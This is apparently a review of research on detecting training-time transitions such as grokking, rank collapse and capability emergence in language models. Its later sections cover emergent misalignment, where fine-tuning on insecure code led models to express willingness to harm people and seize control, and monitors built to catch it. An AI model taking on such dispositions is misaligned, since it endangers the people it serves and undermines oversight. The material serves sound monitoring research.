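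The effective rank of activations may fall earlier. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of activations just before the output layer as the entropy of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, divided by its maximum possible value. In all ten runs of a one-layer transformer, this normalised entropy fell below about 0.61 before test accuracy reached 99 percent, by 1,020 steps on average. For a layer with 128 activations, 0.61 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19. Since 99 percent is a strict criterion, accuracy may already have been rising during part of those 1,020 steps.

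Preventing the fall in entropy by mixing activations delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps when the weight norm was also kept on its normal path, so the norm does not explain the delay. But entropy also collapsed in networks without attention that never generalised. The paper's formula for the number of steps left before generalisation gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps.

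### The commutator defect on three kinds of task

Xu's two papers on the commutator defect contain the most detailed record of lead times. One covers six operations modulo 97. The other adds SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions, and Dyck, a task about nested brackets.

| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Combine two numbers modulo 97 | Turn "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP | Give the nesting depth at each bracket |
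| Weights | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 2,048 | 50 |
| Learning rates | 0.00003 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00003 to 0.01 |
| Runs | 108 | 13 | 16 |
| Generalised | Four of the six operations | 12 runs | 15 runs |

The alarm marks the start of the defect's climb, which is when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu dates generalisation to the first of three consecutive tests with at least 98 percent accuracy. For modular arithmetic, the lead time ends when accuracy first reaches 90 percent.

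On SCAN, the alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised and never went off in the remaining run. For Dyck, the text reports 14 runs with an alarm before generalisation, but the run-by-run table lists 15. The table below gives the alarm step and then the generalisation step for each run.

| Learning rate | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 → 115,000 | – |
| 0.00003 | – | 3,000 → 68,000 |
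| 0.00005 | 1,000 → 14,500; 2,000 → 27,000; 2,000 → 14,000 | – |
| 0.0001 | 700 → 6,500; 1,700 → 7,000; 1,000 → 7,200 | 13,500 → 29,000; 1,000 → 44,000; 9,000 → 32,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 → 1,800; 1,500 → 16,000; 1,500 → 4,000 | 600 → 5,800; 400 → 6,800; 1,000 → 10,800 |
| 0.001 | 800 → 1,700; no alarm → 2,500 | 200 → 2,900; 200 → 4,400; 200 → 7,500 |
| 0.003 | – | 500 → 2,100; 1,000 → 1,200 |
| 0.01 | – | 900 → 11,900; 300 → 2,900; 200 → 3,700 |

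Networks trained on four modular arithmetic operations generalised at all six learning rates, which makes up to 72 runs, but Xu could fit lead times for only 43. At the higher learning rates, networks generalised within about 1,000 steps, and the alarm came at roughly the same time. The paper also covers a much slower setting, where generalisation took about 570,000 steps. It gives inconsistent lead times for this setting: 558,000 steps in one place, 55 percent of the time before generalisation in another, and 400,000 steps in a plotted example.

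### Does the alarm forecast when a network will generalise?

Xu fits a power law to the lead times. For SCAN it is

lead time = 0.149 × (generalisation step)^1.18.

The exponents for modular arithmetic and Dyck are 1.27 and 1.13. Because all three exponents are above 1, Xu concludes that the warning time grows faster than the wait for generalisation, and that generalisation will follow an alarm "within a predictable window".

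The exponents do not support this, because the lead time is the generalisation step minus the alarm step. If the alarm always comes early, the lead time is nearly as long as the wait for generalisation, so the two rise together whatever the alarm measures. Replacing the real alarm with step 1,000 in all 11 SCAN runs gives almost the same fit, with an exponent of 1.21 and 98.5 percent of the variation explained, compared with 1.18 and 99.0 percent for the real alarms.

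The curve also gives impossible or ambiguous forecasts. For the slowest SCAN run, which generalised at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 139,000 steps, so the alarm would have gone off before training started. If the alarm goes off at step 2,000, two generalisation steps satisfy the equation, one near 8,000 and the other near 24,000.

The alarm step gives some information about when a run will generalise. Across the 11 SCAN runs, the logarithms of the alarm step and the generalisation step have a correlation of 0.75, partly because a low learning rate tends to delay both. But runs with the same alarm step can generalise at very different times. The three SCAN runs with an alarm at step 1,000 generalised at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Those runs had different learning rates, but the range is also wide at a single learning rate. All three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001 had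 an alarm at step 200, and they generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

Much of the lead time also depends on the 98 percent criterion. In a separate analysis of three SCAN and three Dyck runs, Xu dated generalisation to the first step with 95 percent accuracy. This reduced the average lead time from about 4,700 steps to 800 for Dyck and from 5,800 to about 2,000 for SCAN, so most of the reported lead time came after these networks had reached 95 percent. In a more extreme case, a Dyck run at the highest learning rate first passed 98 percent accuracy at step 900, the same step as the alarm. Its accuracy then fluctuated until step 11,900, and the table lists its lead time as 11,000 steps.

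### False alarms from the defect

On the two operations modulo 97 that never generalised, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, the defect rose 30- to 50-fold, well beyond the tenfold rise that triggers the alarm. On the operations that generalised, it rose 500- to 2,000-fold. The largest rise without generalisation was 47-fold and the smallest with it was 513-fold, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups in these runs, but waiting for a 500-fold rise would shorten or eliminate the warning. Xu notes that the groups overlap early in training and separate only in retrospect.

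The defect also rose similarly when Xu trained models without weight decay on the operations that normally generalise, but these models did not generalise. Xu therefore describes the defect as a sign that the loss landscape is reorganising, which may or may not lead to generalisation.

The SCAN and Dyck paper reports no false positives among six comparison runs without weight decay because none of those runs generalised. To calculate a false-alarm rate, we would need to know how many of them set off the alarm.

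### Concentration of the weights' path

Xu also measures how much of the weights' movement lies along a single direction. He collects the changes in a weight matrix since the start of training and finds their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation. PC1 is the share of the total variation along that direction. In modular arithmetic, it was between 68 and 83 percent. A random walk also concentrates its movement in a few directions, but Xu found these values 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of comparable random walks.

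A fall in PC1 would mean that the weights had started to move in new directions. In one run on Dyck, PC1 peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87 to 52 percent, while accuracy settled above 98 percent at step 2,900. Xu counts this as a lead of 2,300 steps. But by the 95 percent criterion, the same run generalised at step 600, so there was no lead. On SCAN, PC1 kept rising during and after generalisation. The evidence for modular arithmetic conflicts. The later paper describes a fall before generalisation, but a caption in the earlier one describes concentration increasing as grokking progresses.

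A related signal is the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values of the ten most recent weight updates. In modular arithmetic, this gap shrank in all 12 runs with weight decay, by about 40-fold on average by the time of generalisation, but in only one of 12 runs without it. That is a better record than the defect's, but the comparison runs differed in weight decay, which alters the updates directly. The gap also depends on the size of the updates, so making them all 6.3 times smaller without changing their direction would shrink it about 40-fold.

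### Attempts to speed up or block grokking

Raising the defect did not bring generalisation forward in modular addition, although it should have if the defect helps to cause generalisation. Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction every 50 steps, by up to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. All 27 runs, including those with pushes in random directions, generalised at about step 3,200, the same as untouched runs.

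Blocking part of the gradient had a stronger effect. Xu found the 16 main directions of the weights' path in an ordinary run, then trained again while weakening the part of the gradient outside them. Weakening it by 75 percent delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it altogether prevented generalisation in all 12 runs. Removing the part outside 16 random directions also prevented generalisation, so the complete-removal result is weak evidence that generalisation depends on the learned directions in particular.

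Weakening the gradient by 75 percent outside sixteen random directions made almost no difference, which Xu takes as evidence that the learned directions are special. This control is weaker than it looks, because sixteen random directions among 290,000 contain hardly any of the gradient, so nearly the whole gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size. AdamW divides the gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels such a uniform change. A fairer control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

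The other tasks responded differently. On Dyck, one large push along the commutator direction brought generalisation forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and blocking delayed it to about step 4,500. On SCAN, a similar push prevented generalisation within the training budget, while repeated small amounts of noise at right angles to the gradient seemed to help.

Xu reports that the noisy run on SCAN generalised about 32 percent sooner than the fastest ordinary run, but the stated figures give about 11 percent. The noisy run generalised at about step 8,500 and the ordinary runs between steps 9,500 and 17,500. A 32 percent gain would require the fastest ordinary run to have generalised near step 12,500. The run-by-run table also lists three ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate that generalised between steps 6,500 and 7,200, before the noisy run. The apparent speed-up could easily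 be chance variation between runs.

### Several signals on the same runs

Most of these experiments follow one favoured signal. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) instead reported detections, false alarms and lead times together, and compared their signal with the weight norm. They recorded the probability a transformer gave to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples. Within each stretch of training, they fitted a linear rule for how these probabilities changed from step to step. A large error in this fit means the network's outputs are no longer changing in a simple way.

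Their main rule raises an alarm when this error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They tested it on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
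| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

Only four of the main rule's ten alarms were correct. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval for the median lead time is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of random seeds, the rule detected no grokking runs and raised no false alarms.

When the researchers ranked 22 complete runs by their highest weight norm, a grokking run ranked above a non-grokking one 98 percent of the time. Their own signal managed 41 percent, slightly worse than guessing. But when used as a timed alarm, the norm detected none of the grokking runs, even with a threshold that allowed false alarms in half the comparison runs. Weight decay varied between the runs and affects the norm directly, so the ranking may mainly reflect which setting each run used.

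Halving the learning rate when the alarm went off gave no reliable speed-up, and one of the ten runs failed. Noise added to the weights did about three times as much damage during high-error periods as during low-error ones, which is a reason to avoid intervening when error is high.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a larger comparison, on 466 grokking runs in modular arithmetic and image classification. Howe chose alarm thresholds on one set of runs and measured their lead time on others, allowing false alarms in at most 5 percent of the runs that never generalised. In ordinary image-classification runs, the weight norm gave useful forecasts, and a combination of several signals had a median lead time of 10,400 steps, or 60 percent of the delay before generalisation. When Howe changed training so that networks generalised at unusual norms, the median lead time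 fell to zero for both the weight norm and the combination. A measure of what the network's internal representations contained still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in networks that resembled grokking ones.

No method met the 5 percent limit on the arithmetic tasks. Some networks had developed all the right internal structure but could not generalise, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising. Howe also tried a spectral measure that requires no knowledge of the right structure. It first gave a lead time of 34,200 steps, but then raised false alarms on new runs. On inspection, it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training method.

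An older approach predicts only whether a network will grok. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo and colleagues looked for oscillations in the training loss early in the run, hoping to save computation by stopping runs that would not grok. They used statistics that included the Hjorth parameters, which describe a curve by its variance and by how strongly its first and second derivatives vary. The third parameter is related to time curvature, but it summarises a whole stretch of the curve and does not locate an event within it.

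### When generalisation disappears again

A monitor that stops once a network has generalised can miss a later fall in test accuracy. Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer image classifier for ten million steps without weight decay. Its test accuracy rose after about step 100,000, peaked near step 1,000,000 and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking and report a similar one in a transformer trained on modular addition.

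The researchers tracked the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. In many trained networks, the number of large eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as λ^(−α). Eigenvalues twice as large are 16 times rarer when α = 4 but only four times rarer when α = 2, so a low α means that a few directions are very strong. The average α for two layers of the image classifier was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at the peak of test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. In the theory behind the measure, 2 is the ideal value and lower values are a sign of overfitting. An earlier version of the work, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), used α below 2 to identify the collapse.

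On the same classifier, Prakash and Martin compared α with the weight norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and a measure of circuit complexity. These four tracked the first two phases but did not identify the collapse; the norm, for example, kept rising.

Their main signal for the collapse is what they call a correlation trap. To find one, they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix at random and recalculate its eigenvalues. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so an eigenvalue far outside the range expected for a random matrix suggests that a few entries are abnormally large. The number of traps grew as test accuracy fell. Weight decay reduced both the traps and the loss of accuracy.

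Both α and the trap count can be computed without data, which would make them convenient for monitoring. But α behaved differently in the modular-addition transformer, where it rose during the collapse. Nearly all the eigenvalues there followed a power law, which made α hard to estimate. Prakash and Martin recommend inspecting the eigenvalue plots by eye in such cases.

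## Evidence from large language models in pretraining and fine-tuning

Most networks in the grokking experiments learned a single task. A large language model learns many skills during pretraining, its long first training on general text, and may learn some of them gradually. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks on which finished models do much better once they pass a certain size. During training, the models learned these tasks gradually, and their scores varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next. A jump in ability between a small model and a large one is therefore not evidence that the large one went through a learning event.

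### Effective rank falls, recovers and then declines

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of activations, rather than weights, during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and collected the final layer's vector for the last token of each passage. They calculated the effective rank from the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix. These eigenvalues are proportional to squared singular values, so the strongest directions count for more than in Roy and Vetterli's original formula.

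The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction at least twice in both families of models.

| Phase | Effective rank | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate is rising | Falls quickly | Their outputs are repetitive and ignore the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Short sequences of words that are common in the training text |
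| Compression | Declines | Most of their ability to answer factual questions |

The 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model showed signs of another rise and fall later, so a run can go through the last two phases more than once.

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with counts from the training data to find out what the models learned in each phase. For each token, they found the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counted what came next there. The models' agreement with these counts rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both of the later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, rose suddenly at about the time the agreement peaked.

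The rise on TriviaQA is the clearest link between one of these signals and a useful ability in a large model. But the three phases cover the whole of pretraining, so any new ability must appear during one of them. Li and colleagues give no lead times and describe their findings as mainly correlational. The turn from expansion to compression also becomes recognisable only after effective rank has been falling for a while.

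Some of the suddenness could come from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities look abrupt only because the test gives no credit for partial progress. For example, a model that gets each token of a four-token answer right half the time gets the whole answer right 6 percent of the time, and at 80 percent per token this rises to 41 percent.

Another experiment casts some doubt on whether effective rank tracks accuracy. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of the activations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84 to 23 percent in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and from 97 to 16 percent in the larger OLMo-2 model. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Removing those ten directions and keeping the rest barely changed accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that a measure has to cover all the directions. But effective rank calculated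 from squared singular values depends heavily on the strongest ones, so it could change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

They also reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that learns to pick the right token. Common tokens separate first, and the activations then spread out as the model grows more confident about them. Rare tokens separate last. Because there are fewer dimensions than tokens, the model reuses its strongest directions for the rare ones, and effective rank declines. The decline disappeared when all tokens were equally common, when there were enough dimensions for every token, or when the model trained on squared error, the loss in Mainali and Teixeira's theory. So the late decline may reflect how often different words occur in the data rather than any particular ability.

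### Ability or training settings?

Effective rank would be a poor guide to a model's ability if it mostly reflected the training settings. To test whether it does, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied one setting at a time and measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

| Setting increased | Effective rank | Loss |
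|---|---|---|
| Batch size, from 32 to 512 | Rises | Lowest at an intermediate size |
| Weight decay, from 0.01 to 0.5 | Rises | Worse in the smallest models; a moderate increase helps larger ones |
| Learning rate | Changes little | Improves in small models, worsens in larger ones |
| Final learning rate, from 0 to 10 percent of the peak | Rises | Worse |
| Amount of text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens | Rises | Better |

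The last row combines the effects of more text and larger batches. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so the models that saw more text also had larger batches, which raise effective rank on their own.

Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. Among those with 4 million weights and a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10 to 80 percent. A model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did. Neither reliably predicted how well a model would learn Python code in later training.

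Effective rank was more informative about quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Some of the smallest models had a good loss before quantisation but got much worse after it. Their very low effective rank was a sign of this weakness, which could not be seen from the loss alone.

Small Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, and earlier studies attributed this to a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues found that effective rank did drop sharply as the loss deteriorated in the Pythia model with 14 million weights. They then trained a model with the same configuration, except that each layer ran its attention and feedforward steps in sequence instead of in parallel. Neither the loss nor the effective rank deteriorated. A third model, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended up with a much lower effective rank,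 but its loss did not get worse either.

Alerting whenever effective rank fell below a fixed threshold would have produced a false alarm on the third model. Effective rank fell only gradually in that model, so alerting on abrupt drops might have worked better, but the evidence for this comes from a single model that deteriorated.

Kulkarni and colleagues' findings do not directly contradict those of Li and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues mostly compared finished models, and batch size could raise effective rank throughout a run without hiding how it rises and falls. They also focused on weights, and the effective rank of the final activations varied much less between their models and did not explain differences in performance. They describe Li and colleagues' result backwards, associating low effective rank with memorising short sequences and high effective rank with learning long-range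 connections.

### A boundary early in the training of Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, used activations to distinguish trained from untrained models. They ran 96 long documents through each model and calculated two numbers for every document at every layer:

- how far the document's average token vector is from the average for the other documents, compared with the spread of vectors within the document
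- the participation ratio of that spread, which is roughly the number of directions in which the document's token vectors vary

Plotting these numbers at each layer gives a path for each document. In eight trained models, the paths entered a small central region and stayed there, while in 156 models with random weights, most paths drifted towards the edges. Layers in the random models also tended more to continue the movement of the layer before them. The coefficient for this "inertia" was about 0.29 in the random models and zero in the trained ones.

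Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Almost none of the points from its deeper layers were in the central region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512, and the inertia coefficient had dropped to nearly zero. Pythia has no published checkpoints between these two, so the change can only be dated to between about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens, within the first 0.4 percent of training.

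Song and colleagues compare this change with the formation of induction heads. But earlier work found that induction heads form in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and this change was largely over by step 512, too early to be the same event. It could be a precursor, but one model is not enough to tell, and they report no benchmark scores from before and after the boundary in their main text.

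Position on the chart can also be misleading. At step 0, the deeper layers' points were already in the central region, although the weights were random. Song and colleagues attributed this to paths that were merely passing through, which they needed the inertia coefficient to identify. Since they defined the region using finished models, entering it shows that a model has begun to handle text roughly as finished models do. If the model stays in the region, there is no further signal when it learns something later.

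### Sharpness in a model with 7 billion weights

Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. This measure depends on how far the weights can move along an update before the loss rises. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training and then rose for the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during mid-training, which used 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

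The falling learning rate is the most likely reason that sharpness rose. After a 2,000-step warm-up, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, falling to about 19 percent of its peak by the end of pretraining. The sharpness at which training becomes unstable is almost inversely proportional to the learning rate, so this threshold grew about fivefold. In mid-training, the learning rate fell to zero. Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to rise for this reason, and they did not link any part of the sharpness curve to an ability of the model.

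Li and colleagues measured effective rank in the same published run, so someone could plot sharpness, effective rank and test scores together without training a new model. Sharpness and effective rank both fall early, but both falls overlap with the learning-rate warm-up, so neither is good evidence of a learning event without a comparison run that has a different warm-up.

### Skills that arrive while the total loss stays smooth

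Signals computed from the whole model can miss a skill that affects only a few predictions. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA, a method that splits the loss by token and by direction of movement in the weights. For a small movement, the change in a token's loss is approximately the sum, over all directions, of the slope in each direction multiplied by the distance moved along it.

If a token's loss has slopes of 3 and −2 in two directions and the weights move by −0.1 in each, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The total loss falls by only 0.1, so it doesn't show most of the improvement in the first direction. POLCA keeps the two contributions separate and adds a correction for the curvature of the loss.

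The method has four steps:

1. At regular intervals, find a direction in which the loss landscape curves sharply and that is perpendicular to the directions already found.
2. For each token, add up the changes in loss from movement along each direction.
3. Discard directions that raise the average loss over the run, and tokens whose loss rises along a given direction.
4. Group the remaining tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

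Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some of these additions require carrying a 1 from one column to the next. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to the positions of digits in the answer, and carries made up at most 51 percent of any group. When they used POLCA, carries made up 97 percent of one group. The sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, in 36 percent of the POLCA groups but in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

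These comparisons somewhat favour POLCA because it produces a set of groups for each of up to 50 directions, which gives it more chances to find a nearly pure group. However, a version that split the loss by individual weights reached 79 percent carries in its purest group, and only 2 percent of its groups changed late. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, not just the splitting.

They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and found 26 usable directions. In 22 of them, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted mostly of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly while its ordinary loss curve stayed smooth. Along another direction, the loss moved one way for phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital", and the opposite way for similar constructions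 such as items in a list.

The evidence for English is weaker than for addition, because there is no list of the right skills to compare the groups with and because Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the automatic labels by hand. Still, the experiments support the view that a smooth total loss can hide abrupt changes in its parts. We don't know whether the same is true of models hundreds of times larger. POLCA needs sharp directions of the Hessian and frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and the researchers expect both to be obstacles at larger scale.

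### Predicting what fine-tuning will damage

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on narrower data. It can improve one ability while damaging others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers often mix in some of the original pretraining text to limit the damage, but they have to decide how much text to include.

Kalra and colleagues suggest using relative critical sharpness to decide. They calculate an update from the fine-tuning data, then find the smallest step along it that makes a different loss rise, such as the loss on pretraining text. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by that step size.

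For example, suppose a step of size η changes the loss on maths by −10η + 50η² and the loss on pretraining text by −η + 50η². The maths loss rises above its starting value once η exceeds 0.2, and the pretraining loss once η exceeds 0.02. Both losses curve equally along the update, but the critical sharpness is 10 for maths and 100 for pretraining text because the pretraining loss initially falls a tenth as fast. So a high relative critical sharpness can mean that the landscape is sharp or that the gradients of the two losses point in different directions. If the update raises the pretraining loss immediately, relative critical sharpness is infinite.

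Kalra and colleagues started from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B and calculated updates from various mixtures of pretraining text and maths. When the mixture was mostly maths, relative critical sharpness was about ten times higher for pretraining text than for the other tasks. Adding pretraining text to the mixture lowered the sharpness for pretraining text. When the mixture was almost entirely pretraining text, sharpness rose for maths and for two benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The sharpness curves crossed when about 70 percent of the mixture was pretraining text. This mixture allowed the highest learning rate before any of the losses began to rise.

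They then trained the model on 1 billion tokens, varying the share of pretraining text and the learning rate. GSM8K scores improved most with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but MMLU scores fell. MMLU scores stayed highest when the learning rate was below the critical value for the pretraining loss. The best compromise was about 60 percent pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003.

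Here a curvature measurement made before training usefully indicated what the model would later gain and lose, and it took far less computation than training on every mixture. But the close match between 70 and 60 percent comes from one model and one pair of benchmarks. For OLMo-2's mid-training mixture, the measurement suggested 60 percent pretraining text, whereas its developers chose roughly 50 percent. Kalra and colleagues have not tested that prediction on benchmarks. The method predicts the effect of an update, but not when during fine-tuning an ability will change.

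### Effective rank in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through three stages of training that turned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, into an assistant called Tülu 3.1. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It rose again during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell steadily during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

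The fall coincided with a change in how the model solved competition maths problems. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a problem in at least one of 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in at least one of 256. Attempts beyond the first few mostly help with problems that a model rarely solves. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has an 8 percent chance of solving it within 16 attempts and a 72 percent chance within 256. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more reliable at finding common solutions but less likely to find some rare ones.

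This is limited evidence for using effective rank in reinforcement learning. The curve declined throughout the stage, with no distinct event, and the training method itself could have caused the trend. The direction of the change also does not reliably indicate whether a model is improving. In pretraining, effective rank fell as answers to factual questions improved, while in reinforcement learning it fell as the range of solutions narrowed.

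### When emergent misalignment appears

Developers would particularly want a warning of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful data from a narrow domain makes a model harmful in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, GPT-4o expressed a willingness to harm people and take over the world.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the point in training when this happens. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored how well the completions matched human values. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned when it scored significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

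Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. The table gives the last checkpoint before misalignment and how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step, of 40 | Task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | 24 | 97% |
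| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before they became measurably misaligned. This could still be early in the run, as with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had 32 of its 40 steps left. A bend in the training loss would mainly show when the models learned the task, which could be well before they became misaligned. The timing of misalignment is approximate because a small change in behaviour can go undetected until it is statistically significant.

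The order also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, after learning only 39 percent of the task on average. They attribute the difference to medical advice more closely resembling the test's questions about harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found the two kinds of learning hard to separate. Across different learning-rate schedules on one narrow dataset, it found no strong run that fitted the data equally well while staying better aligned.

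### Gradient norm and rotation of the weights

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them called an adapter. The simplest adapter is a rank-1 matrix, the product of two vectors. Its effective rank is always 1, so only its size and direction can change.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that such an adapter underwent a sharp transition as the model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each, and tracked the length of the gradient and the rotation of the adapter's vectors.

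Rao and colleagues measure rotation at step t by drawing one arrow from the vector at step t to its position five steps earlier and another to its position five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn, and 1 if it doubles back. If the vector has hardly moved, noise determines the angle, so they leave out very short arrows.

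The rank-1 adapter rotated suddenly near step 200 of the first stage, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in the misalignment scores. Rotation had many peaks and troughs in the later stages, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had one peak near step 200, which they consider spurious. It also jumped each time they switched datasets. A monitor would have detected these switches, but the developers would already know about them.

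The evidence against rotation as a signal is weaker than it sounds. Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from a different run, which used larger adapters throughout the model. They also studied only one base model. Their experiments do at least show that the earlier result does not carry over easily to a similar setup.

The total change in a model may also be a poor guide to its alignment. In 2025 Arnold and Lörch split the change in behaviour during such fine-tuning into parts. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of this work, changes in alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total, and alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A gradient or rotation signal could easily respond to the rest of the change instead of the loss of alignment.

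Results from adapters may not apply to training that changes all of a model's weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same insecure code. LoRA made the model broadly misaligned and moved its activations towards a direction associated with misalignment. Full fine-tuning did not make the model broadly misaligned, and it moved the activations away from that direction.

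### Dating a change in behaviour

We can't tell whether a signal gives early warning of a change in behaviour unless we know reliably when the behaviour changed. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, training on a little safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again after they returned to risky advice. Any signal that coincided with the apparent recovery in the first experiments might therefore have reflected answer length.

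*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the questions and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Changing any of these could change when a transition appears to happen in training. A low overall rate can also hide large changes in particular behaviours, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

### Signals aimed at a particular behaviour

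A more specific signal has worked better. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far fine-tuning moved a model's activations along seven chosen directions, which correspond to traits relevant to alignment. In the four models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, a single line accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance in this movement.

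The resulting monitors were tested on 468 checkpoints from three datasets that had not been used to build them. They missed 1.8 percent of misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of the others, a rate that would produce about two false alarms in a run with 100 harmless checkpoints. They outperformed monitors based on random directions or on the directions of greatest variation in the activations.

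These error rates measure how well the monitors recognise misalignment at a checkpoint, not how well they forecast it. Nghiem and colleagues also tested larger models, longer training and full fine-tuning, and found that the signal could persist but the monitors might need recalibrating. Developers also have to choose the traits in advance, so the method does not solve the problem of finding abilities that nobody thought to test.

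## Monitoring a live run and deciding when to test the model

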